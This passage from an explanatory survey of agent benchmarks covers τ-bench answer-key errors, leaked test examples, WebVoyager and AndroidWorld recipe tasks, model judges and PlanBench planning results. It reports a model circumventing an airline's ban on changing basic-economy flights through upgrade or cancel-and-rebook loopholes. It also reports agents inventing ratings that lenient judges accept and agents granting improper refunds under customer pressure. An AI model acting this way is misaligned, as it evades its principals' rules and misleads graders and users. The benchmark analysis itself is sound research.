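Every agent scored higher on the corrected tasks, but the gains varied widely. GPT-5 went from the lowest of the three Amazon scores to the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tied on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks, the original order of the three Amazon agents could easily have been due to chance. But one would also expect uneven gains from correcting answer keys that contradict the policy, because those keys took the most points from the agents that follow the policy best.

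Better marking accounts for only part of the gains. Cuadron and colleagues added detail to the simulated user's instructions, which probably made some tasks easier to solve and to mark. Anthropic's corrections dealt partly with a policy gap that its own new model had been using, so the company had an interest in the outcome, but it made the corrections available for others to inspect.

Princeton dropped the faulty tasks, which avoided having to write new keys. Excluding 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent reliably solved 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10.0 of the remaining 25, so agents had reliably solved almost none of the faulty tasks.

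In single runs, by contrast, the 13 agents on Princeton HAL's leaderboard average 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 retained tasks. If both averages describe the same runs, the agents passed about a quarter of their attempts at the excluded tasks. Agents could evidently pass a faulty task occasionally, but almost never five times in a row. This would happen if success depended on how the simulated user interpreted a vague instruction in each run. Such tasks affect measures like pass^k most, because those measures require success every time.

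Dropping tasks makes the scores less precise. The best agent scored 83.1% on the 26 remaining tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 65% to 93%.

Wrong answer keys also affect how closely an agent's confidence appears to match its results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a version of the Brier score. For each task, it squares the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares over all tasks, so a perfect score is 1.

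An agent that handles a request correctly and is 90% confident of it has a squared error of 0.01 on that task if the answer key is right, but 0.81 if the key is wrong. On Princeton HAL's leaderboards, the 13 agents average 0.53 on this measure for the full set and 0.67 for the retained tasks. Part of their apparent overconfidence therefore came from errors in the benchmark.

Even with a correct answer key, the benchmark doesn't measure some important differences between agents. In 13 of the 25 tasks that the Princeton researchers judged sound, the simulated user has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a judging model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo both failed many tasks and had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give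 in, so its failures would have cost an airline more money.

### Test tasks in the prompt

An agent can also score too well because its prompt contains the answers. Princeton's leaderboard used to include a ready-made "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contained worked examples for the model to imitate. On 8 December 2025, the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, reported that the file of examples included tasks from the test set. The Princeton team withdrew all of the agent's results.

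The leak was in the harness, so any model run in it would have received the examples, even one that had never encountered the benchmark. Anyone who compared the example file with the test set could have found the overlap. The more common concern is that a model has seen the tests during training, which is difficult for outsiders to check.

A score far above 70% on the uncorrected airline tasks would be a reason to look for leaked answers, because an agent would have to reproduce the answer key's mistakes to get there. Cuadron and colleagues put the practical ceiling for these tasks at roughly 70%. An agent that solved all 26 of the tasks Princeton retained and none of those it excluded would score 52% on the full set. The best results left on Princeton's leaderboard are 56.0%, which o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reached in a single run.

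### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

One group of disputed failures involved neither a wrong value nor a vague instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes τ²-bench runs in which customers wanted to change basic economy flights. The policy forbids such changes, and the answer key expected the agent to refuse. The model found two ways to help:

- **Upgrading first.** Basic economy customers may change their cabin, and customers in higher cabins may change their flights. The model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. It could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.
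- **Cancelling and rebooking.** The model cancelled the reservation and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a modification.

Nobody had instructed the model to look for such routes, and it continued to use them across several evaluation checkpoints. Its written reasoning often expressed sympathy for the customer, such as "This is heartbreaking" when one needed to reschedule after a death in the family. In another case, the model explicitly considered the upgrade and concluded that the plan was within the policy.

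These runs can be read as good service, since the policy permits both the upgrade and the later flight change, and the customer pays the difference in fare. Similar steps count as correct in other benchmark material. For one task in τ-Bench Verified, Cuadron and colleagues cite the rule that a basic economy customer should upgrade to economy before changing flights. In another of their corrected tasks, the agent upgrades a ticket to business class so that the customer can cancel it. In the original τ-bench paper, the agent correctly offers to cancel and rebook the recently bought basic economy ticket to Los Angeles.

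These workarounds can also be read as evasion. The ban on changes presumably exists to make the cheapest fare inflexible, and it loses most of its effect if an agent always knows a way around it. Anthropic itself describes the behaviour as exploiting loopholes and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It refers readers to its tests for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose.

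The right reading depends on the details of the run. If the customer keeps the upgraded ticket, the airline has sold a more flexible fare under its own rules, and the agent seems to have done nothing wrong. If the agent reverses the upgrade as soon as the flight has changed, the upgrade served only to get around the ban. Cancelling and rebooking is acceptable if the ticket qualifies for cancellation, but otherwise violates the policy. Under the answer key, the agent fails in all these cases because it changed the database, just as it would if it had ignored the policy and changed the basic economy flight directly.

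Anthropic then made the policy more explicit by stating that it was intended to prevent modifications by any path, not only direct ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been applying the rules as written and would respect the airline's purpose once told what it was. The case is harder when an agent can guess a rule's purpose but the wording allows something else. Transferring the customer to a human would be cautious and would probably pass the test, because a transfer leaves the database unchanged.

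Anthropic advises companies to write policies that name the outcomes they want to prevent as well as the methods.

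## Finding and managing recipes on websites and phones

Each airline task in τ-bench is meant to have a single correct outcome. That is seldom possible on a recipe website, where many dishes can satisfy the same request and ratings change from day to day. But in a recipe app on a phone, a program can set the contents before a run and inspect them afterwards. Two widely used benchmarks include recipe tasks, one on a website and the other in a phone app, and their scores have very different weaknesses.

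### Baked salmon on a live website

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes 643 tasks on 15 public websites, 45 of them on the recipe site Allrecipes. One task is to find a baked salmon recipe that takes less than 30 minutes to prepare and has a user rating of at least four stars.

The agent works in a real browser. At each step it receives a screenshot in which the harness has numbered the links, buttons and text boxes. It can click a numbered element, type, scroll, wait, go back, switch to Google or give its answer, and it has at most 15 steps. In this run it answered with "Baked Dijon Salmon", rated 4.6 stars with a preparation time of 15 minutes. The run counted as a success, but a recipe's preparation time may leave out the time in the oven, so someone who wanted to eat within half an hour might not have counted it as one.

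A stored answer would not have been enough to grade the result, because other salmon recipes would also have been correct. Only 22.3% of WebVoyager's tasks have a complete and reasonably stable list of correct answers. For the rest, the answer key contains only examples of correct answers, so a person or a model has to judge the record of the run.

In another Allrecipes task, the agent had to find a Beef Wellington recipe with at least 200 reviews and 4.5 stars, and give its main ingredients. The ingredients were several scrolls down the page, but the agent lost track of which way to scroll and never found them. He, Yao and colleagues link repeated mistakes like this to the harness, which kept only the three most recent screenshots in the prompt. Getting stuck while navigating caused 44.4% of the failures they examined.

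Human graders judged that the agent solved 53.3% of the Allrecipes tasks and 59.1% of all tasks. A version that received each page as text, without screenshots, solved one more Allrecipes task. Recipe pages are mostly text, so seeing the layout apparently gave the agent little advantage.

### How well a model judges the runs

Human marking is slow, so He, Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as the judge. It received the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched the human ones 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.70). With only the last screenshot, agreement fell to 75.3% (kappa 0.51).

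The researchers then ran agents on three models and had each model judge all of them:

| Judge | Agent on GPT-4V | Agent on Claude 3 Opus | Agent on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each judge gave its highest score to the agent that ran on the same model as the judge, so the winner differed from judge to judge.

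The judge's prompt may also let invented details pass. It tells the judge to trust the screenshots if they contradict the agent's answer, but to accept the answer if it contains something that no screenshot shows. An agent may therefore pass after inventing a rating for a page it never opened.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people mark the runs of six agents. Unsupported claims in the final answers frequently led WebVoyager's judging method to pass runs that people had failed. In one run, an agent asked to find cars near Kentwood, Michigan, listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby. The judge also had trouble with long runs because it could not handle the number of screenshots.

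*WebRetriever* (2026) tested the same method on another set of web tasks, again with agreement below the original figure:

| Benchmark | Judging model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4V | 85.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 73.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | o4-mini | 78.7% |
| WebRetriever | o4-mini | 70.8% |
| WebRetriever | A Claude Sonnet model | 77.1% |

Even these agreement rates can make a judge look more reliable than it is. On Online-Mind2Web, people judged 30.0% of the runs by an agent called Browser Use successful. A judge that rejected every run would therefore have agreed with them 70.0% of the time, only 1.3 percentage points less than WebVoyager's method with GPT-4o, which agreed 71.3% of the time.

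Xue and colleagues designed a replacement, WebJudge, which lists the requirements in the request, selects the relevant screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer. With o4-mini, its verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs. Under its prompt, an agent must use the website's filters for certain requirements, and fails if it types all the conditions into a search box, because the results might not meet them. An agent could therefore fail even if it found a suitable salmon recipe this way.

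### Half of the tasks with a search engine

Xue and colleagues also built a deliberately simple agent. It writes one Google query, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there, without using the website's own search, filters or menus. Human graders judged that it solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager and 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. The WebVoyager sample covered all 15 sites, so only about seven of its tasks can have come from Allrecipes, which is too few to treat 51% as a success rate for recipes.

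WebVoyager was supposed to test navigation within websites, but an agent can complete about half of its tasks by searching Google instead, which is where most people would start looking for a recipe. A sensible baseline for the benchmark is therefore around 50%, much as the baseline for the original airline tasks is 38%, the score an agent could get by doing nothing.

The reported WebVoyager scores for OpenAI's browser agent Operator and for Browser Use were both close to 90%. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders judged 61.3% of Operator's runs and 30.0% of Browser Use's successful. The drop has several causes, since the tasks were harder, the instructions ruled out Google, and Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's lenient judge. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of grading because it is based on the original benchmark, though it revises the tasks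 and gives human annotators uniform rules. Operator scored 68.6% on it.

### Deleting recipes from a phone

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, use an emulated phone with 20 apps and 116 kinds of task. Thirteen of these involve Broccoli, an app for storing recipes:

| What the agent has to do | Kinds of task | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add one recipe given in the request | 1 | 24 |
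| Add several recipes given in the request | 1 | 68 |
| Add recipes from a picture or a text file | 2 | 26 and 48 |
| Add only those recipes in a file that take 10 minutes | 1 | 52 |
| Delete named recipes | 4 | 10 to 34 |
| Delete exact duplicates, keeping one copy | 3 | 10 to 34 |
| Delete recipes that use a given ingredient | 1 | 40 |

The last of these reads, "Delete the recipes from Broccoli app that use {ingredient} in the directions." A program picks the ingredient at random. Before the run, the harness sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 and fills the app's database with recipes. If the ingredient is garlic, it might add three recipes whose directions mention garlic and five whose directions do not.

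The agent receives a screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen, or both, and it can tap, long-press, type and scroll. A title such as "Tomato soup" doesn't show whether the directions mention garlic, so the agent has to open and read the recipes. When it declares the task complete, a program queries the app's database. The run passes only if the three garlic recipes are gone and the other five remain, regardless of what the agent reports in its last message.

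For tasks that add recipes, the program checks for the expected rows. These tasks therefore test careful copying, because a recipe with a wrong preparation time does not match the expected row.

The random values also let researchers repeat a task with different content. In three runs of the full benchmark with different values, the original paper's best agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The scores differed partly because the values can change how hard a task is. In an expenses app, the agent could enter an expense under "Housing", which was visible, but consistently failed with "Food", which it could reach only by scrolling sideways. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automatic check that every random combination is feasible. AndroidWorld also varies only the values in the request, not, for example, the appearance of the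 apps.

Human performance was 80.0%, measured with two software engineers who had one attempt at each task. Most of their errors were misreadings or small slips, such as using the wrong file extension. The best agent's headline score in 2024 was 30.6%.

### Recent scores

Agents now solve most of the Allrecipes tasks. *Best-of-Q* (2026) used 590 WebVoyager tasks repaired to withstand changes to the websites, 40 of them on Allrecipes. With GPT-4.1, success on the recipe tasks ranged from 69.0% to 94.0% across three ways of running the agent. The 95% Wilson interval around 94.0% on 40 tasks is about 82% to 98%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, the highest success rate was 69.2%.

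Published scores on the full WebVoyager benchmark depend heavily on who or what graded the tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026) lists a closed system at 88.6% on WebVoyager and 57.3% on Online-Mind2Web, but the entries in its table use different subsets of tasks and different judges. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reran five models on an offline copy of all 643 tasks, where a program can check which pages the agent visited and what it changed. The models scored 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points below their reported scores on the live sites. The best model in the comparison, Fara1.5-4B, reached 68.0%.

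Some of the runs counted as successes on live websites had left a shopping cart empty or a booking unsubmitted. Recipe searches don't change anything on the site, so they can't fail this way. The correction for such errors may therefore be smaller for Allrecipes than for a shop, although invented ratings would still be a problem.

AndroidWorld has less room for improvement. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that a system from the company Minitap, which divides each task among several agents, scored 100%, including all the recipe tasks. *ScopeAct* (2026) later tested the same system and found that the official checking program wrongly rejects some correct end states. For example, the phone's settings show 100% brightness for any internal value from 249 to 255, but the program accepts only 255.

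The faults affected five kinds of task, none involving recipes. Correcting them turned 12 of Minitap's 348 results from failures into successes. Minitap's score from the official program in those runs was therefore at most 96.6%, and some of the shortfall from 100% was due to errors in the program. *MAPLE* (2026) also reports faults in the apps and emulator, and step limits that are too low for some tasks.

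An agent with a near-perfect score on Broccoli may still fail in another recipe app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests mobile agents on the same goals in alternative apps and finds that they generalise poorly. Of its 100 task templates, 48 come from AndroidWorld.

### Wrong verdicts on computer-use tasks

The largest recent audit of this kind of scoring examined similar methods, though it included neither benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible as supplied.

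| Benchmark | What the scoring program checks | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

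Of the five benchmarks, WorkArena is the closest to AndroidWorld's recipe tasks, because both use a program to check stored records. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs, but with so few runs the true rate of wrong verdicts could be as high as 14%. AssistantBench, like WebVoyager, depends on live websites. One agent tested on it had to find a place to eat, but the first search engine returned an error and the second required proof that the visitor was human.

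The overall rate is uncertain. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. On these harder cases, annotators judged 7.7% to 20.2% of the verdicts wrong, depending on the annotator. The two models recognised 8 and 6 wrongly failed runs without screenshots, compared with 14 and 10 with them.

Dong and colleagues did not review any runs marked as passes, so their result can't show whether scores are too low overall. If an agent had an official score of 60% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, correcting them would add about four points. Correcting wrongful passes would lower the score. Wrongful passes probably matter more for WebVoyager, because its judge readily accepted invented answers.

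### What recipe tasks measure

Finding a recipe on a website mainly requires filtering. The agent has to turn "at least 200 reviews" into a condition and check it against the page. Web agents are weak at this. When Xue and colleagues examined Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web, 57.7% involved wrong or missing filters and sorting, often with numbers or dates. Operator once filtered for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the requested range was 2004 to 2012.

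Deleting duplicate recipes or recipes that contain garlic requires the agent to find matching entries. Choosing a dish from a list of ingredients with two lookup functions also requires matching, while adding recipes to the app requires accurate data entry. Some of these runs are long because the agent repeats the same work. AndroidWorld's step limits are about twice the number of steps a person needs, which implies that a person takes roughly 34 steps to add several recipes. The agent can add them in any order, and entering one doesn't make the next harder.

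Long runs still test whether an agent keeps track of what it has done. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the most common type of failure was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 29.5% of the 122 genuine failures. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen kept showing no results. The Beef Wellington run failed in a similar way, although the ingredients were only a few scrolls further down the page. An agent can avoid such failures by noticing that nothing has changed, without planning many moves ahead.

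## Writing plans for Blocks World: PlanBench

PlanBench gives a model the rules of Blocks World, a starting position and a goal, and the model writes out the whole plan. A program then carries out the plan and passes or fails it. The model can't correct mistakes along the way, whereas an agent that is deleting recipes can look at the screen after each tap and fix an error.

### Why planning researchers use blocks

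Automated planning is the branch of computer science that writes programs to find sequences of actions, and Blocks World has been one of its standard tests for decades. The puzzle is useful because its rules are complete and researchers can easily adjust its difficulty. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* points out that problems get harder as blocks are added, and a program can generate any number of new ones. For *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), researchers generated 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of 3 to 39 actions.

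The other attraction is that a program can check any plan exactly. The checker stores the current state $s$ as a set of facts, such as "the red block is clear". Each action $a$ has a list of facts that must already hold, $\text{pre}(a)$, a list that it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and a list that it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The checker allows the action only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and then computes the next state:

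$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

After the last action, it looks for every goal fact in the final state.

Suppose the red block stands on the blue one, and the blue and green blocks stand on the table. The goal is to have blue on green. Here are four plans that a model might write:

| Plan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue; put down red; pick up blue; stack blue on green | Valid, four actions |
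| Unstack red from blue; pick up blue; stack blue on green | Rejected at step 2 |
| Unstack red from blue; stack red on green; pick up blue; stack blue on red | Every step legal, but the goal is not met |
| Unstack red from blue; stack red on green; unstack red from green; put down red; pick up blue; stack blue on green | Valid, six actions |

The second plan fails because the hand is still holding the red block when it has to pick up the blue one. The third leaves the blue block on the red one instead of the green one. The first and last plans are valid, but only the first is as short as possible.

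PlanBench's main test accepts any valid plan. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4's plan passed even though it moved a red block to the table unnecessarily and used six actions where four would have been enough. A separate test requires an optimal plan.

### The prompt and the first scores

The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, each a different colour. The shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions. The prompt gives the rules in plain English, then a solved problem, then a new problem for the model to solve in the same format, one action per line. A program translates these lines into formal notation and passes them to a plan checker. If the program can't find a plan in the reply, the answer counts as wrong.

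GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems (34.3%). When the prompt asked for an optimal plan, it solved 198. It also did badly at following a plan. Given a starting position and a list of legal actions, it predicted the resulting position correctly in only 31.8% of cases, so finding a plan was probably not its only difficulty.

PlanBench also has a formal version in PDDL, the notation that planning programs read, where the first action above becomes `(unstack red blue)`. A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), compared the two versions. The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved.

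| Prompt | Plain English | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| With a solved example | 206 | 75 |
| Without one | 210 | 106 |

GPT-4 scored at most half as high in PDDL as in plain English, even though PDDL is more precise. Including a solved example barely changed its score in plain English and seems to have lowered it in PDDL.

In the same study, 50 people each saw an example and then tried one problem. Of these, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although they hadn't been asked for the shortest plan. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 65% to 87%, so people did much better than GPT-4.

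### Attack, feast, succumb, overcome

Blocks World is so common in textbooks and on the web that a model might produce a plan by recalling similar text. To test for this, PlanBench includes a "Mystery" version that uses the same rules with different words. Drew McDermott introduced this technique to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that competing programs did not depend on knowing a particular puzzle.

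| Blocks World | Mystery version |
|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Attack, succumb |
| Stack, unstack | Overcome, feast |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | One object craves another |

One version of Blocks World in PlanBench replaces the usual names with unrelated words, so "unstack red from blue" might become "feast object a from object b". Another replaces them with random strings of letters and digits. A conventional planning program solves both versions as well as the original, because it uses only the logical form of the rules.

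Without an example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 Mystery problems and none of the problems with random strings. With an example, it solved 26 Mystery problems and 12 with random strings. Later the researchers added a key to the Mystery prompt that explained each word in terms of blocks. A model that could translate and plan should then have done about as well as on the ordinary version, but GPT-4 solved only 10%.

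This is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but weaker evidence about how much of the remaining difficulty was planning. Words like "pain" and "harmony" are misleading, and people would presumably find them confusing too, though the human baseline covers only the ordinary version. The words also led Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse to answer, which had nothing to do with planning, and its safety filter rated the request as possibly dangerous.

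### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to write a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran the preview version on PlanBench within about a week of its release (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024).

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, ordinary names | 97.8% of 600 |
| 3 to 5 blocks, Mystery names | 52.8% of 600 |
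| 3 to 5 blocks, random strings | 37.3% of 600 |
| 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names | 23.6% of 110 |

Llama 3.1 405B scored 62.6% on the first set, the best result for an ordinary model, and no ordinary model had reached 5% on the Mystery set. The larger problems need at least 20 actions, and most of the ones o1-preview solved need fewer than 28.

The fall from 97.8% to 23.6% may not be due to problem size alone. The printed prompts for the small problems are in plain English, while those for the larger ones are in PDDL, the format in which GPT-4 had scored much lower. Nobody reported o1-preview's score on the small problems in PDDL, so the effects of size and format are hard to separate.

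One of its printed answers shows how a few wrong actions can invalidate an otherwise workable plan. Six blocks are stacked in the order a, c, e, f, b, d from the bottom up, and the model has to rebuild the tower in a different order. It correctly puts d on the table and lifts b. At step 4 it stacks b on c, which is still under e and f, so the plan is invalid. The rest of the plan would work if the model put b on the table at step 4 and left out the next two actions.

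The researchers also wrote 100 problems with no solution, for example by asking for c on d and d on c at once. The model identified 27 of them as unsolvable. It produced a full plan for 54 and an empty plan for the other 19. One response included the argument that a block two levels up counted as being "on" the bottom block.

Another objection to o1-preview was its cost, about $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

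### Newer models on small and large problems

The original set has since become too easy for some models, even with the names changed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, averaged about 97% over four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 alone did less well in the same study. It scored far below a system that had it write PDDL, and that system solved every problem in three of the four sets.

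Renaming still makes models work harder. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, does very well on both versions in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), but its successful Mystery solutions typically take 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning, much more than the ordinary ones. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The best evidence on larger problems comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which introduced 45 new Blocks World tasks with 5 to 477 blocks. The models had no tools and one attempt at each task. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL, solved examples from two other puzzles and a short checklist. The renamed version replaced every name with a random string.

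| Solver | Ordinary names (of 45) | Random strings (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

The improvement since GPT-4.1 is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over Scorpion Maidu is less certain, because the 95% interval for 35 out of 45 (64% to 87%) overlaps with the interval for 29 out of 45 (50% to 77%). Gemini 3 Pro's better score on the renamed tasks may also be due to chance.

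Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition, had 30 minutes per task, but it is a general planner with no special knowledge of blocks. The Gemini models often used the same method as ProcLLM's human-written network, which starts by unstacking every block. A short program using that method would find a valid plan for all 45 tasks. The models' achievement was tracking hundreds of blocks in text without error, more than finding a plan that a planner had missed.

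Renaming also no longer reliably hides which puzzle the model is solving. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocks World from the structure of the rules, even though every name was a random string, and it could then use whatever it had learned about the puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues could partly control for this with their other seven puzzles. The model never recognised four of them, and on those four it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. So recognition can't account for most of its ability, though it may well have helped with Blocks World.

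### Finding the shortest plan

Putting everything on the table is safe but wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro does better than that. They built towers in which a few target blocks lie buried, and the goal is to stack the targets in a given order. In most of their problems each target is in a separate tower, so the length of the shortest plan follows from a simple formula. If $T$ is the set of targets and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$,

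$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and each target block except the lowest takes two more. In one problem with 50 blocks in six towers, the goal is to put block b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with over 100 targets. When it failed, it usually found no valid plan at all, rather than a longer one. Its successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of the plan's length, which suggests that it worked through the towers one block at a time.

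Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with near-perfect efficiency. On the problems with a growing number of targets, about 58% of the plans were valid, but only 21% of the problems got a shortest plan. With two targets in each tower, where the order of clearing matters more, the share of valid plans stayed the same, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. The conventional planners in this study had a limit of 60 seconds, so their failures are weak evidence of what they could do with more time.

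### Thirty blocks and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models can't plan comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles at increasing sizes. The puzzles were Blocks World, Tower of Hanoi (moving a pile of discs between pegs), a jumping game with checkers, and River Crossing (pairs of people share a small boat). On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. On Blocks World, accuracy collapsed at about 30 blocks.

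Apple's puzzle has only three places where a stack can stand, whereas PlanBench's has an open table. Suppose there are four blocks. The first stack holds A with B on top, the second holds C with D on top, and the third place is empty. The goal is a single stack in the first place with D, B, C, A from the bottom up. On an open table this takes four moves: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B, A onto C. With three places it takes seven, because A and B have to leave the first place before D can go there, and there are few other places to put them. The solver also can't use the method of spreading every block on the table.

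In June 2025 Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapses came mainly from the design of the experiments. The reply makes several points:

- A Tower of Hanoi solution with $N$ discs has $2^N - 1$ moves, so the longest answers exceed the models' output limits. Models also cut long lists short on purpose. When the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves, they did very well with 15 discs.
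- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models failed for not solving it.
- The Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the checker accepted any valid sequence. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Finding a nearly shortest one is easy.

Only the last point concerns blocks, and the argument about output limits does not apply to them. A simple method solves Apple's puzzle with $N$ blocks in $2N - 1$ moves. The method is to move all of the first stack except A onto the second stack, put A in the empty third place, move the other first-stack blocks onto A, and then take blocks alternately from the second and third stacks. Thirty blocks take 59 moves, or about 600 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. That is less than 1% of the 64,000-token limit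 for Claude and DeepSeek-R1.

The objection to the word "minimum" is fair, because a model following it literally could have wasted effort proving that its plan was the shortest. But Lawsen ran no experiment to test this. The revised Apple paper removes the word from the prompt, although the main text still describes the objective as a minimum number of moves, and the answers to critics don't discuss the change. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reports on Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, so the effect of the wording on Blocks World remains a guess.

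The effect would have to be large to explain the results on small puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks, where neither the length of the answer nor the search for a shortest plan should matter much. That figure also helps explain the collapse on larger puzzles. A model that gets through seven moves 44.1% of the time is right about 89% of the time on each move. At the same rate, it would get through 59 moves about once in a thousand attempts, so accuracy can fall to zero at 30 blocks without any sudden change in how the model reasons.

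Shojaee and colleagues were right that these models planned unreliably, and the reply leaves that finding on Blocks World mostly intact. Later results count against the broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Within a year, Gemini models were solving most of a set of problems with up to 477 blocks. This shows that models can now produce long plans, but not that a current model would solve Apple's version, because those problems had an open table. An open table may make the task much easier. Corrêa and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 45 such tasks, all with five or more blocks, and it solved 19. That is about the same rate as it managed with four blocks in three places, though the prompts also differed.

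### Planning without looking

PlanBench measures whether a model can work out, in text, the effects of each action in its plan. This is part of using tools, since an agent should be able to predict what a cancellation will do before making one. But the model never carries out its plan or sees a result, so PlanBench doesn't measure whether it would notice a mistake.

When Valmeekam and colleagues sent GPT-4 the checker's error messages and let it try again up to 15 times, it solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had previously failed. It needed fewer than four rounds of feedback on average. With the same feedback, it solved only 5 of 50 Mystery problems that it had previously failed. PlanBench also includes a test in which something unexpected happens halfway through a plan. GPT-4 solved 48.1% of those problems, but the prompt describes the change, so the model doesn't have to discover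 it.

The test also bars the model from writing a program or calling a planner, which would be the most sensible approach for anyone with a computer. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a correct answer from a tool would show nothing about the model's own reasoning, and they compare the rule to a mathematics exam without software. The rule is reasonable for measuring what a model can work out unaided, but an employer choosing an agent would care more about whether the blocks end up in the right place.

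## Moving the blocks with tools

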